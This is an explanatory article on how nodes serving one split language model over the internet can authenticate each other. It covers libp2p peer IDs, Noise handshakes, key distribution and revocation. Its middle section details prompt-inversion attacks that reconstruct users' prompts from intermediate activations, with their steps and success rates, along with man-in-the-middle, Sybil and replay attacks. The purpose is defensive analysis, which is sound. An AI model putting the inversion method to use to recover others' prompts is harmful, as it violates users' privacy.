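# How machines that share one language model can verify each other without a central authority

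## Serving one model on strangers' machines

Decentralised inference runs a large language model on machines that belong to different people and exchange data over the public internet. A large language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. The parameters are arranged in a stack of layers, and every token passes through the layers in order. Each machine holds a few consecutive layers, runs them on the output of the layers before, and sends the result on. These machines are called nodes, and a node's peers are the other nodes. A node's operator is the person or organisation that owns and administers it.

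The main reason to split a model is its size. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which volunteers jointly serve BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, BLOOM needs 352 GB of memory, which takes 44 graphics processors (GPUs) with 8 GB each, or 22 if the parameters are stored at 8 bits. Open models have since grown much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits each.

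The owner of a single GPU can also keep the parameters in ordinary memory and copy them to the GPU layer by layer. For BLOOM, the copying alone takes at least 5.5 seconds per token, which in theory limits the speed to 0.18 tokens per second. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.83 tokens per second for BLOOM on 14 personal and university servers across Europe and North America.

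The other reason to serve a model on strangers' machines is to use idle hardware. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) points to cloud GPUs that stand unused because of placement constraints, and to gaming cards in private homes that can run a useful slice of a model. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheduler for pools of volunteer GPUs that assembles a new chain for each request from whichever copies of the model's layers are expected to give the lowest delay. In such a network, a node's neighbours can change from one request to the next, so checking them once is not enough.

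### What passes between the nodes

The two common ways to split a model across machines are tensor parallelism and pipeline parallelism. Tensor parallelism divides every layer among several machines, which then have to combine their partial results within each layer. That requires very fast links, and Chen and colleagues put home connections at 20 to 500 Mbit/s, between 500 and 2,000 times slower than the links inside a cluster. Networks of strangers therefore use pipeline parallelism, which keeps each layer whole on one machine and sends data over the internet only between one group of layers and the next.

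Apertus 70B, an open model from Swiss public institutions, makes a convenient example. According to *Apertus* (2025), it has 80 layers and represents each token as 8,192 numbers. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, kept that architecture for the current version. Four nodes, A to D, can take 20 layers each, which comes to about 35 GB of parameters per node at 16 bits. A request then runs as follows:

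1. The client, meaning the user's own software, cuts the prompt into tokens and looks up a list of 8,192 numbers for each one in a table.
2. The client sends these lists to A, which runs layers 1 to 20. The output is again 8,192 numbers per token. This list, which one group of layers passes to the next for each token, is the activation.
3. A sends the activations to B for layers 21 to 40, B sends its output to C, and C to D.
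4. D returns the output of layer 80 to the client, which computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one.
5. The client sends the new token through the same chain, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

An activation of 8,192 values at 16 bits each takes 16 KiB per token per hop. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore sends about 16 MB over every link, which takes 1.3 seconds at 100 Mbit/s. Petals compresses activations to 8 bits, which halves these figures. After the prompt, each step sends only one token, and 16 KiB crosses the same link in about a millisecond, so latency matters more than bandwidth. In the 2023 experiments, Llama 2, a model of similar size, ran on three servers and generated 2.29 tokens per second at both 1 Gbit/s and 100 Mbit/s. The rate fell to 1.57 when the round trip rose from under 5 milliseconds to 100.

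Any security check that needs an extra exchange with the peer adds a round trip. The delay is acceptable when a connection opens, but hardly acceptable at every token.

Chen and colleagues also measured transfer times for a 30-billion-parameter model split over three machines. Moving 416 KB from one stage to the next took 10 milliseconds in a data centre and 58 milliseconds between Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Inside a data centre, network cards can move data directly from one GPU's memory to another's. Over the internet, the activations have to go through the host computer's ordinary memory, where its processor packs and encrypts them. Encryption protects the activations in transit, but the operator controls that memory and can read them before encryption and after decryption, unless the hardware prevents it.

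### Why a node has to remember a request

Each layer contains an attention step, which relates the current token to all the tokens before it. For this it needs two lists of numbers per earlier token, a "key" and a "value" (the name has nothing to do with cryptographic keys). Computing them afresh for the whole text at every step would waste a great deal of work, so each node stores them for its own layers. This store is the key-value cache. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives its size:

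bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Apertus 70B has 8 key-value heads per layer with 128 numbers each, so a node with 20 layers stores 2 × 20 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 81,920 bytes (80 KiB) for every token, five times the size of the activation that produced them. Each node stores 82 MB for the 1,000-token prompt and would store 20 GiB for 262,144 tokens, the longest text that Apertus 1.5 accepts.

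Each node keeps its own cache and sends out only activations, so a request must stay with the same four nodes until it ends. During that time, each node holds data derived from the user's whole conversation. If C drops out halfway, its cache is lost. In Petals, the client keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage. It finds another node with the same layers and sends it the stored activations, which the new node uses to rebuild the cache. A node that joins at the 900th token therefore receives data derived from all 900 tokens, so it needs the same vetting as the node it replaces.

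### The cryptography involved

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a given new output, or two different inputs that yield the same output. A 32-byte hash can therefore identify a 35 GB file of weights. Petals can also use hashes to check activations. A server can send its output to both the next server and the client, which can then compare hashes. Matching hashes confirm that both received the same numbers, but not that the numbers are correct.

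A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true. Signing also does not hide the message, according to NIST's *digital signature* entry.

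A public key does not show who owns it. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain person, organisation or machine. IEEE's *Digital signatures* describes the usual arrangement, in which certificate authorities issue these statements. They are the most familiar form of central authority in the field. Anyone who relies on a certificate trusts the checks that the authority made before signing, and trusts that nobody has stolen the authority's private key.

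Key exchange lets two machines agree on a secret over a line that others can read. In the classic version, Diffie–Hellman, both sides know a number *g* and a large prime *p*. One picks a secret *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p*; the other picks a secret *b* and sends *g^b* mod *p*. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get *g^(ab)* mod *p*, which they use to encrypt the rest of the conversation. If the numbers are large enough, an eavesdropper who sees both messages has no practical way to compute the result.

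Key exchange alone doesn't establish who is at the other end. An attacker who sits between two parties can run one exchange with each of them, then decrypt, read and re-encrypt everything that passes. To prevent this man-in-the-middle attack, each party whose identity matters signs the exchange with a key that the other side already has reason to accept. TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, combines all these parts. The IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, whose current text dates from July 2026, requires the server to authenticate itself but makes client authentication optional. That is enough for a web shop, but two nodes should authenticate each other, so that B knows it is sending to C and C knows the activations come from B.

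### Four questions about a neighbour

Before B forwards a user's activations to C, B's operator has reason to ask four things about C.

1. Which key does it hold? The answer ties the connection to a particular private key, and so to whatever name or history goes with that key.
2. What is it running? This covers the program, the weights and the hardware. A node with the right key may run a modified program that writes every activation to disk.
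3. Who controls the machine? Somebody can open the case, attach a probe to the memory or swap a part, and that may be a different person from the one who installed the software.
4. Did it compute correctly? The right program on a well-guarded machine can still return wrong numbers if a chip is faulty. Unlike the other three, this question has no answer until the work is done.

Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others, and each has its own techniques. Much of the difficulty is in combining them to ensure that the machine with the right key is also the one with the right software.

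The attackers differ in which answers they try to falsify. A network eavesdropper runs no node and copies the traffic on a link, for example at an internet provider. An eavesdropper who can also change the traffic may become a man-in-the-middle. An impostor gets a peer to mistake one machine for another, or to believe that a machine has properties it lacks, for example that a home PC is a server with protected memory.

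Operators are harder to guard against because they have a legitimate place in the chain. A curious operator runs the layers correctly, so the neighbours notice nothing, but keeps a copy of the activations. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reconstruct most of a prompt from these activations. A cheating operator returns an incorrect output. The 2022 Petals paper says an operator might do this to influence other people's text or, in a network that pays its nodes, to collect the reward without doing the calculations.

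In the last attack, called a Sybil attack, one operator poses as many independent nodes. Suppose a client distrusts C and checks its output by sending the same activations to a second node with the same layers. If one person runs both nodes, matching results don't show that the output is correct. *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this attack in its threat model, which assumes that an attacker controls less than half of all resources but may hold several identities.

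### What ownership settles

A single company that runs A, B, C and D in its own data centre can answer all four questions because it controls the machines. Wang and colleagues describe centralised inference as assuming that machines, network paths and execution environments are "under common administrative control". The company issues the keys and has a list of which machine holds which. Its staff install the software. The machines are in a building that it locks, or in one whose owner has signed a contract with it. No node gains anything by skipping work, so the company only has to look for faults, and it can rerun a calculation on another of its machines when a result looks odd. Dishonest employees and successful break-ins remain possible. The user verifies almost nothing beyond the company's certificate and trusts the company for the rest.

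With four operators, each of these answers fails. There is no common issuer of keys, and anyone can generate a new key pair in a fraction of a second. C's operator has full rights over C and can alter the program, then have the altered program report the hash of the original. B's operator has never seen the room where C stands, and if C is rented, its operator may not have either. An operator who skips work now saves money at another's expense. Sanctions are also weaker, because a company can dismiss an employee or sue a supplier, but in a permissionless network, which any operator can join without approval, a cheat can discard a key and return with a new one.

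In 2022 Borzunov and colleagues advised people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up their own closed Petals network. The advice is sound, but it brings back the common administrator, or at least relies on a circle of acquaintances. The client also still needs a way to tell that the machine answering its connection is one of the trusted servers.

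## What a dishonest node can read and alter

C's operator can see the activations even when the links are encrypted, because C has to decrypt them to run its layers. The operator sees 8,192 numbers per token, which look nothing like text, and some designs rely on that. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) calls recovering the input from such numbers "computationally intractable without access to the embedding matrices". The embedding matrix is the table in which the client looks up each token's embedding, the first list of numbers for that token, and everyone in a network that serves an open model has this table.

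Node A receives the embeddings themselves, so its operator can find each token without an attack, by looking up its embedding in the published table. The operators of B, C and D receive numbers that earlier layers have transformed and mixed with information about the preceding tokens. Recovering the text from these numbers is called prompt inversion.

### How prompt inversion works

The operators of an open model can download all its weights, not just those of their own layers. C's operator can therefore run any text through layers 1 to 40 and compare the outcome with the activation that B sent. Trying every possible text is hopeless, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000^50 prompts of 50 tokens. Qu and colleagues narrow the search in three steps:

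1. The attacker starts with arbitrary embeddings, one per token, runs them through the preceding layers and measures how far the outcome is from the recorded activation. Embeddings consist of continuous numbers, so the attacker can calculate which small changes would reduce the difference, make them, and repeat.
2. Many meaningless embeddings produce almost the same activation as the real prompt. To avoid them, the attacker adds a penalty that grows with the distance between each guessed embedding and the nearest embedding of a real token.
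3. The attacker then settles the tokens one by one from the beginning. For each position, a few candidates come from the tokens closest to the guessed embedding, and a few more from a small language model that predicts the next word. The attacker keeps the candidate whose activation fits best. This works because an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it.

The first two steps together minimise

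‖F(v) − h‖² + λ · Σᵢ minₜ ‖vᵢ − E(t)‖²

where *F* stands for the preceding layers, *h* for the recorded activation, *v* for the guessed embeddings, *E(t)* for the embedding of token *t*, and λ for the weight of the penalty.

A matching activation usually means the text is right, because a language model of the usual type almost surely produces a different activation for every prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved this. A model's output varies smoothly with its weights, and the weights that give two different prompts the same activation form a vanishingly thin set, like a line on a plane. Random starting weights fall outside that set with probability one, and ordinary training does not lead into it. The proof holds even for the last token's activation alone, so in principle that single list of numbers identifies the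 whole prompt.

Somebody could still construct an exception, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding, and the proof does not cover models with rounded weights. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on six models and found no two prompts with the same activation. They also found none after rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits.

The result applies to texts, not to arbitrary numbers. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that a model is not strictly invertible, because several of its operations turn different inputs into the same output. The attacker therefore has to stay close to real tokens.

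### How much of a prompt a node recovers

Qu and colleagues tested their attack on Llama-65B, an 80-layer model from 2023, with four participants running 20 layers each. The client was the first participant and the attacker was the last, so the activation the attacker received had already passed through 60 layers. The attacker only copied it. On 150 airline reviews from the website Skytrax, the attack recovered 88.4% of the tokens, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. Without the penalty and the token-by-token matching, it recovered only 38.5%.

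Position in the chain made little difference. The second participant recovered 92.0% and the third 90.5%. Names were harder to recover, and the last participant got about two thirds of them completely right. In one review, the flight number JP650 came out as "pp250", but nearly everything after the first sentence was correct.

Users sometimes fine-tune a public model with small private adjustments and give each node only the adjustments for its own layers. An attacker then has to estimate the other nodes' adjustments along with the prompt. Prompt recovery still reached 85.4% on Guanaco-65B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-65B.

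A plain search works even better on short prompts. In *Hidden No More* (2025), Thomas, Zahran and colleagues skip the optimisation and test possible tokens at each position until one fits. The number of trials grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, not exponentially, and using a language model to propose likely tokens first cuts it to about 100 per token. The same team tested the attack on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025). At each of the six depths tested, it perfectly recovered every prompt from Gemma 2 2B and at least 99.7% from Llama 3.1 8B. A 50-token prompt typically took two minutes.

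Longer prompts can also be reconstructed. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a medical enquiry of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B. The reconstruction scored 86.9 out of 100 on a measure of token match that penalises both missing and wrongly added tokens. The attack also worked on Llama 3.3 70B, but it took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory.

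Keeping the weights secret makes inversion harder but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker without them can collect activations for their own texts and train a second model to translate activations back into text. Dong and colleagues used fewer than 10,000 general training examples and reached a token match of 91 on mental-health enquiries sent to Llama 3.3 70B, but only 60 on programming tasks, which resembled the training texts less. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) reports more than 90% accuracy for two attacks and typically more than 50% for a third that works under tighter constraints.

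The answer is as exposed as the prompt, because its tokens go through the same chain. D can read the answer most easily, by applying the model's public output step to its own result as the answer forms. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) partly reconstructs the prompt from the text of an answer alone, though much less exactly than others have done from activations.

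### Keeping the first layers on the user's machine

Running the first few layers on the user's machine keeps the embeddings hidden from every node, but an attacker can still recover much of the prompt. In Cunningham's tests, an attacker recovered about 59% of the tokens when the user's machine kept two layers and about 35% when it kept eight. These figures depend on the strength of the attack, and later work suggests that they are far too low. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, kept five layers on the user's machine and still recovered about 99% of the tokens on Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this took about seven minutes per prompt on one gaming graphics card. Qu's method reached 98.5% in the same comparison.

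Running more layers locally helps a little. Fan and Wang varied the number of local layers on a small Qwen3 model, after setting half of the values in each activation to zero to make the attack harder. The share of correct tokens in the reconstructed questions fell from 99.8% with two local layers to 77.7% with seven. But Qu and colleagues recovered 88.4% through 60 layers of a larger, 80-layer model, and a user who can run that many layers has little need for the network.

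Cunningham's design also assumes that the server does not know the weights of the local layers, so the user of a public model would have to fine-tune them first. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, tested a stronger version of this arrangement, in which the user keeps both the first and the last layers and fine-tunes them privately. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the attacker can use the public versions of those layers as good substitutes. With these and 50 sample texts, the attack scored between 0.80 and 0.99 on a combined measure for prompts and answers, compared with 0.32 to 0.85 for an earlier attack. Gu and colleagues propose a defence that trains the private layers to differ more from the public ones. This may suit a hospital with its own model, but not someone who just wants to use the model that the network already serves.

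### Disguising the activations

The client can instead change the activations before sending them. The simplest way is to add random noise, but noise strong enough to hide the prompt also ruins the answer. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, Qu and colleagues still recovered 79.5% of the tokens, although the generated text was already much worse, with a perplexity of 14.2 (perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and lower is better). Fan and Wang reduced recovery to below 4% on a small model with strong noise, but the model's answers became useless.

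Rounding has the same drawback. The 8-bit compression that Petals uses to save bandwidth leaves inversion highly accurate. Compression to 4 bits makes inversion much less accurate, but it raised the perplexity to 28.3 in Qu's experiments.

Fan and Wang make reconstruction harder with the same amount of disturbance by calculating which numbers in the activation matter most for reconstruction and changing the activation accordingly. When they set the smallest 70% of the numbers to zero, an attacker's reconstruction of general questions to Qwen3-0.6B was still 70% correct. When their method chose which 70% to set to zero, the reconstruction was only 18% correct. They tested this only against their own attack, so a better attack might recover more.

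Permutation has already failed in this way. It shuffles the numbers in an activation, which leaves an attacker with an astronomical number of possible orders. *PermLLM* (2024) combined shuffling with cryptography to run a model of 6 billion parameters. *CENTAUR* (2024) used a similar approach and stated that nobody had yet broken it. Less than six months later, Thomas and colleagues recovered the prompts almost perfectly from three such schemes. Shuffling changes the order of the numbers but not their values, which are enough to recognise the right token among the candidates, so the attacker never has to search through the possible orders.

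The same team proposes Cascade, a scheme that splits the tokens among nodes so that no node sees the activations for the whole text. This makes the search much harder because an attacker with gaps in the sequence has to guess several missing tokens at once. *Hidden No More* describes Cascade as secure against the known attacks and still efficient. In a network of strangers, though, a Sybil attacker who runs several of the nodes can close the gaps. Attention also requires nodes that hold different tokens to exchange data in every layer. With 80 layers and a 50-millisecond round trip, one exchange per layer would add four seconds to every token.

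Encrypted computation offers the strongest protection. With homomorphic encryption, a node calculates on encrypted numbers and never sees the real ones. In secure multi-party computation, several parties each hold a part of the data that reveals nothing on its own, and they calculate the result together. This protects the user as long as the parties do not pool their parts. But according to Thomas and colleagues, multi-party methods are thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, and Qu and colleagues consider homomorphic encryption too slow for practical use. If a chain that produces two tokens per second ran a thousand times slower, each token would take more than eight minutes.

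### What a node can change

An encrypted link also ensures that nobody alters an activation between B and C, but C can still send D something other than the true output of its layers. Any list of 8,192 numbers has the right format, so D cannot tell by looking at it whether C ran its layers.

C can change the activation at random, which spoils the answer, or deliberately, to influence what the model writes. Dong and colleagues cite research on controlling which concepts a model expresses by manipulating its internal states, and a dishonest node could do the same. The false activation also affects D's key-value cache, which affects all later tokens. If the client picks a different token as a result, that token goes back through every node.

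An operator can also save money by running a cheaper model. C can store its weights at 4 bits instead of 16, which reduces them from 35 GB to about 9 GB, or skip some of its layers, since a layer's output has the same format as its input. The text may remain fluent enough that the user does not notice. C cannot substitute 20 layers from a smaller model, because the next node could not use their output. But an operator who secretly runs all four nodes could let a small model write the answer, then return numbers that lead the client to pick the tokens in that answer.

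Replaying an old result takes even less work. C sends an activation that it computed for an earlier token or another request. The numbers come from a real calculation, and if C signed them at the time, the signature is still valid. A signature therefore has to cover the request and the position in the text as well as the numbers.

Finally, a node can delay its result or send nothing. The client cannot easily distinguish this from a broken connection, and has to find a replacement. In Petals, the replacement receives all the stored activations. An attacker who can knock C offline and has another node ready with the same layers may therefore get the user's text without having been in the original chain.

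### Why the checks have to come first

In principle, another node can expose a wrong result by repeating the calculation. If the two results differ, the client can discard the answer and the network can refuse to pay. Repeating the calculation does not reveal that a node copied an activation, because that node still returned the correct result. The operator can also keep the copy until better methods of recovering the text from it appear. Earlier methods recovered less than a quarter of the tokens from a set of Llama-65B activations, while Qu's method recovered almost nine tenths from the same set.

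The client therefore has to check all four nodes before it sends anything to A, and check any replacement node before sending it the stored activations.

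## Keys, peer names and encrypted channels between nodes

Before B can check anything else about C, it needs a connection that ends at C and that nobody in between can read. Nodes without a common administrator can set one up with keys they generate themselves. The example here is libp2p, a peer-to-peer networking library that Petals uses.

### A name made from a key

When C first starts, its software generates a long-term key pair, the identity key, and derives a name called the peer ID from the public half. libp2p describes the peer ID as a hash of the public key, which lets other nodes verify that the key securing a connection belongs to that name. Nobody has to assign the name, and two nodes will not get the same one by chance.

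Some peer IDs contain the whole public key instead of a hash of it. libp2p's code for the programming language Rust does this with short keys. libp2p's *peer ids* gives examples of both kinds, including a hashed ID that begins with "Qm" and one beginning with "12D3KooW" that contains a complete key for Ed25519, a common signature scheme. Either way, anyone who has the ID can check whether a given public key matches it.

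A full address puts the ID after the network location, as in `/ip4/203.0.113.50/tcp/31337/p2p/12D3KooW…`. B uses the first part to connect, and the last part determines which key the node at that location must prove it holds.

### The handshake

The exchange that sets up a secure connection is called a handshake. libp2p's *What are Secure Channels* lists two options, TLS 1.3 and Noise. The Noise Protocol Framework is a construction kit for handshakes in which the parties run several Diffie–Hellman exchanges and hash the results into a shared key. The variant for libp2p comes from yusefnapora (2022), in *noise-libp2p*. Each node has a second key pair besides its identity key, called the static key, which it uses only for key exchange. It also generates a temporary key pair for every connection. If B dials C, they exchange three messages:

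1. B sends its temporary public key, unencrypted.
2. C sends its own temporary public key. Both sides can now calculate a first shared secret, and C encrypts the rest of its message: its static public key, its identity public key, and a signature over the static key made with the identity key.
3. B checks the signature and compares the identity key with the peer ID it dialled. It then sends its own static key, identity key and signature, also encrypted, and C checks the signature.

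A node that receives an invalid signature must drop the connection immediately. Otherwise, both sides derive two session keys, one for each direction, from three shared secrets:

session keys = H( g^(tB·tC), g^(tB·sC), g^(sB·tC) )

Here *H* stands for the hashing steps, *tB* and *tC* for the temporary private keys, and *sB* and *sC* for the static ones. Noise uses an elliptic curve rather than powers modulo a prime, but the principle is the same. Because the first secret is new for every connection, someone who records the traffic and later steals the static keys still cannot decrypt it, provided the nodes have deleted their temporary keys.

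B waits for one round trip and can send data right after the third message. After that, securing the channel adds very little overhead. Each encrypted message holds up to 65,535 bytes, including 16 bytes that reveal any tampering, so the 16 KiB activation of one Apertus token fits in one message.

The handshake messages can also carry a few settings, but yusefnapora forbids putting user data in them. When C sends the second message, it does not yet know who is dialling, and some handshake messages may be open to replay.

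With TLS 1.3, each node presents a self-signed certificate. The certificate contains the identity key's signature over the key that TLS uses, so no certificate authority is involved.

### The man in the middle

Without signatures, an attacker can read the traffic between two nodes. Suppose B and C use plain Diffie–Hellman with small numbers, *g* = 5 and *p* = 23. B picks the secret 6 and sends 5^6 mod 23 = 8. C picks 15 and sends 5^15 mod 23 = 19. An attacker, M, controls a router between them and replaces both numbers with 5^13 mod 23 = 21. B then calculates the key 21^6 mod 23 = 18, and C calculates 21^15 mod 23 = 7. M can calculate both keys, as 8^13 mod 23 and 19^13 mod 23. M decrypts B's activations with 18, copies them, encrypts them again with 7 and passes them on to C. B and C notice nothing, because the number each received looks as random as the real one.

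To impersonate C in the libp2p handshake, M has to send B a static key signed with C's identity key. M can get a genuine key and signature by dialling C, which sends them to anyone who connects. But M does not have C's static private key, so it cannot calculate g^(tB·sC), and B fails to decrypt the message. If M sends a different static key, C's signature does not match it.

M can still sign with their own identity key. All the signatures are then valid, but the key matches M's peer ID instead of C's. B must therefore compare the two IDs to detect M, and programmers can leave this check out. In the Go library documented in pkg.go.dev's *go p2p tls@v0.0.3*, a program that leaves the expected peer ID empty accepts any peer. The signature check can also be faulty. Vulners' *OSV:CVE-2022-24759* describes a TypeScript version of the Noise handshake that did not validate signatures correctly, so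 a man-in-the-middle could pose as other peers and get them banned. Versions 4.1.2 and 5.0.3 fixed the bug.

C can't check B's identity as well as B can check C's, because B chose the connection. Cosmos explains that in CometBFT, a peer-to-peer program for blockchains, only the node that dials can authenticate the other as the peer it wanted. C learns which key B holds but has no expected ID to compare it with. The client could provide one by sending every node the four peer IDs in the chain. CometBFT has an optional list of admitted keys for the same purpose.

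### What the handshake proves

After a successful handshake, B knows that the other end holds a static key that C's identity key has signed. As long as both private keys are still secret, the other end is C, and nobody else can read the traffic or change it unnoticed.

B does not know whether C is honest, because a curious operator who stores every activation can still pass the handshake. Wang and colleagues write that self-generated identities "do not imply trust". libp2p's *Security Considerations* calls authentication only half of what most systems need. The other half is authorisation, deciding what each peer may do, which libp2p leaves to the application.

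The handshake also doesn't show that C is a separate party, since one operator can generate any number of keys. C may not even be a single machine, because an operator can copy the same private key to ten computers, although Petals' *Launch your own swarm* tells operators to give each peer a unique identity.

Finally, B may have got C's peer ID from a false list, in which case the handshake securely connects B to the wrong machine.

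### Where the expected key comes from

Without a certificate authority, B has to learn C's key in another way, and each of the options still makes B rely on somebody.

| How B learns C's key | Who could still deceive B | What can go wrong at first contact |
|---|---|---|
| From an address that contains the peer ID | Whoever supplied the address | B connects securely to the wrong node |
| Over another channel, such as a phone call | Anyone who can change messages on that channel | B receives an attacker's ID in place of C's |
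| Trust on first use | Whoever answers the first connection | B stores the attacker's key and later rejects the real C |
| From people who vouch for it | Any voucher between B and C | B knows none of the vouchers, or the vouchers are colluding |
| From an append-only public log | Whoever gets a false entry into the log | B uses the false key before C's operator discovers it |
| From a registry, possibly on a blockchain | A large enough group of those who maintain it | B starts from a false registry |

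**Addresses that contain the peer ID** protect B if somebody takes over C's IP address or redirects its domain name, because the new machine lacks C's private key. Petals's code includes such addresses for the public nodes through which newcomers join the network. Users therefore get the keys to expect from these nodes with the software, and anyone who can tamper with the download can replace those keys.

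Another channel works well between people who know each other. SwarmLLM's *Joining the Network* explains how the program's users send friends an invite code or a full address. The code is encrypted only to hide the IP address from a casual look, and anyone with the whole code can decode it. The encryption also doesn't stop an attacker on the messaging service from replacing the code with their own.

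People who compare peer IDs by eye need to compare the whole string. Each character in an ID has 58 possible values, so an attacker can match the last four after about 58^4 ≈ 11 million attempts, which takes an ordinary computer minutes.

**Trust on first use** means that B accepts the first key it sees for C and expects the same key from then on. An attacker must intercept the first connection and keep intercepting later ones to avoid discovery. This suits two nodes that work together for months, but in a network like Parallax, which assembles a new chain for each request, many connections are first contacts. If the key changes later, B cannot tell whether C has a new key or somebody is attacking.

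**Vouching** became known through the email encryption program PGP. Suppose B has met A's operator and knows A's key. If A's operator has signed a statement that a certain key belongs to C's operator, B accepts that key too. Longer chains are weaker. If each of three vouchers is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time. An attacker can also create hundreds of identities that vouch for each other, so B should count only chains that begin with somebody it knows. This excludes newcomers who know nobody in the network, so the network is no longer permissionless.

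**A public log** records statements such as "this key belongs to University X". Browsers already rely on such logs for web certificates. The log's operator arranges the entries in a tree of hashes, so that one 32-byte hash at the top, the root, depends on all of them. B can verify that a log of *n* entries includes a particular one by using about log₂ *n* further hashes, or 20 hashes (640 bytes) for a million entries. Nobody checks whether a new entry is true, so the university has to watch the log and report any key listed under its name that it does not own. A dishonest operator could hide a false entry from the university by showing it a different version of the log from the one B sees, so the two should compare root hashes over a connection that the operator does not control.

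**A registry** checks entries before accepting them. *PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to a committee. Each node in its network runs a complete model, but the registry would work the same way for a model split across nodes. Nodes register their public keys and IP addresses, and users download a list that more than two thirds of the committee has signed. The design tolerates *f* compromised members out of 3*f* + 1. With four members, one may be dishonest and a list needs three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of whom must be honest, so the committee can't sign two contradictory lists unless an honest member signs both.

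Fang and colleagues want committee members to have credentials, such as being a well-known university research team. This spreads authority over several organisations but does not remove it, since somebody has to decide who qualifies. The committee's keys are public, but a newcomer still has to get them from an honest source.

A blockchain can replace the chosen committee with validators who qualify by locking up money. It records which account registered a key and when, but not who owns the account, so an impostor can register "University X" before the university does. Most users also read a blockchain through somebody else's server, and they can't detect false entries from that server unless their software checks the proofs.

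### Stolen and replaced keys

Anyone who copies C's private key can pose as C from any computer. The original key keeps working, so C's operator may not notice. Petals stores the identity key in a file whose path the operator specifies, and a thief may find a copy in a backup or disk image. CometBFT refuses a connection from an ID that is already connected, but this reveals the duplicate only if both machines contact the same peer. If the thief connects first, that peer refuses the real node.

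The static key needs protection too. C's signature over it has no expiry date, so a thief with the static private key and the signature can impersonate C without the identity key. It is therefore good that yusefnapora advises against saving static keys to disk and allows a new one for every session, but switching to a new static key doesn't invalidate a stolen one.

Replacing the identity key is harder because a new key gives C a new peer ID, so C loses its reputation and its place on other nodes' lists. Petals generates a new identity at every start unless the operator specifies a key file. That may be fine for a volunteer's GPU, but a node that newcomers use to join the network needs a permanent address.

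C can preserve continuity by signing a notice with the old key that names the new one. But a thief who has the old key can do the same, and peers that receive two different notices cannot tell which is genuine. It is safer to keep a master key offline and use it to sign working keys that are valid for, say, one day. A thief who breaks into the node then gets only a key that soon expires. The other nodes need software that recognises C by its master key and checks the dates on its working keys.

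Revocation means declaring a key invalid without naming a successor. Peers can act on a revocation whether the owner or a thief signed it, since either way someone other than the owner may have the key. Getting the revocation to every peer is harder. An attacker who controls B's internet connection can block it, so B should stop accepting a key when it has no recent confirmation that the key is still valid.

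The nodes' shared storage is also unreliable for such messages. Hivemind, the library Petals is built on, keeps a dictionary distributed across the nodes. Every entry has an expiry time, and an entry that expires later replaces one that expires sooner. C's operator would have to keep renewing the notice, and a thief with the same key could presumably overwrite it.

A registry can revoke a stolen key by dropping it from its next list, but a node with the old list will still accept it. Wang and colleagues handle identity registration and penalties separately from inference to avoid slowing it down, but a node may then keep sending activations to whoever holds the stolen key until it learns of the revocation. Revocation does not close connections that are already open, so a node should check its peer's key again at least before each new request.

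### Authentication in Petals, Parallax and llama.cpp

Petals authenticates keys but lets anyone join its public network. Hivemind passes its networking to a separate libp2p program. A new node joins by dialling one or more initial peers whose addresses contain their peer IDs, so the first connection has an expected key. The node gets other peers' IDs from the network itself, so those IDs are only as reliable as the information the network provides.

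Petals recommends setting up a private network for sensitive data, but its instructions for doing so do not include a list of admitted keys. A new server needs only the address of an existing peer, so apparently anyone who learns that address and can reach it can join. An operator who wants a closed network has to add a firewall or a check of peer IDs.

Parallax also builds on libp2p, through a communication library called Lattica. An operator who adds a machine can specify the peer ID of the scheduler that assembles the chains, which protects the connection to the scheduler. But if nodes then learn their neighbours' IDs from the scheduler, a dishonest scheduler can put any machine into the chain, and all the handshakes will still succeed.

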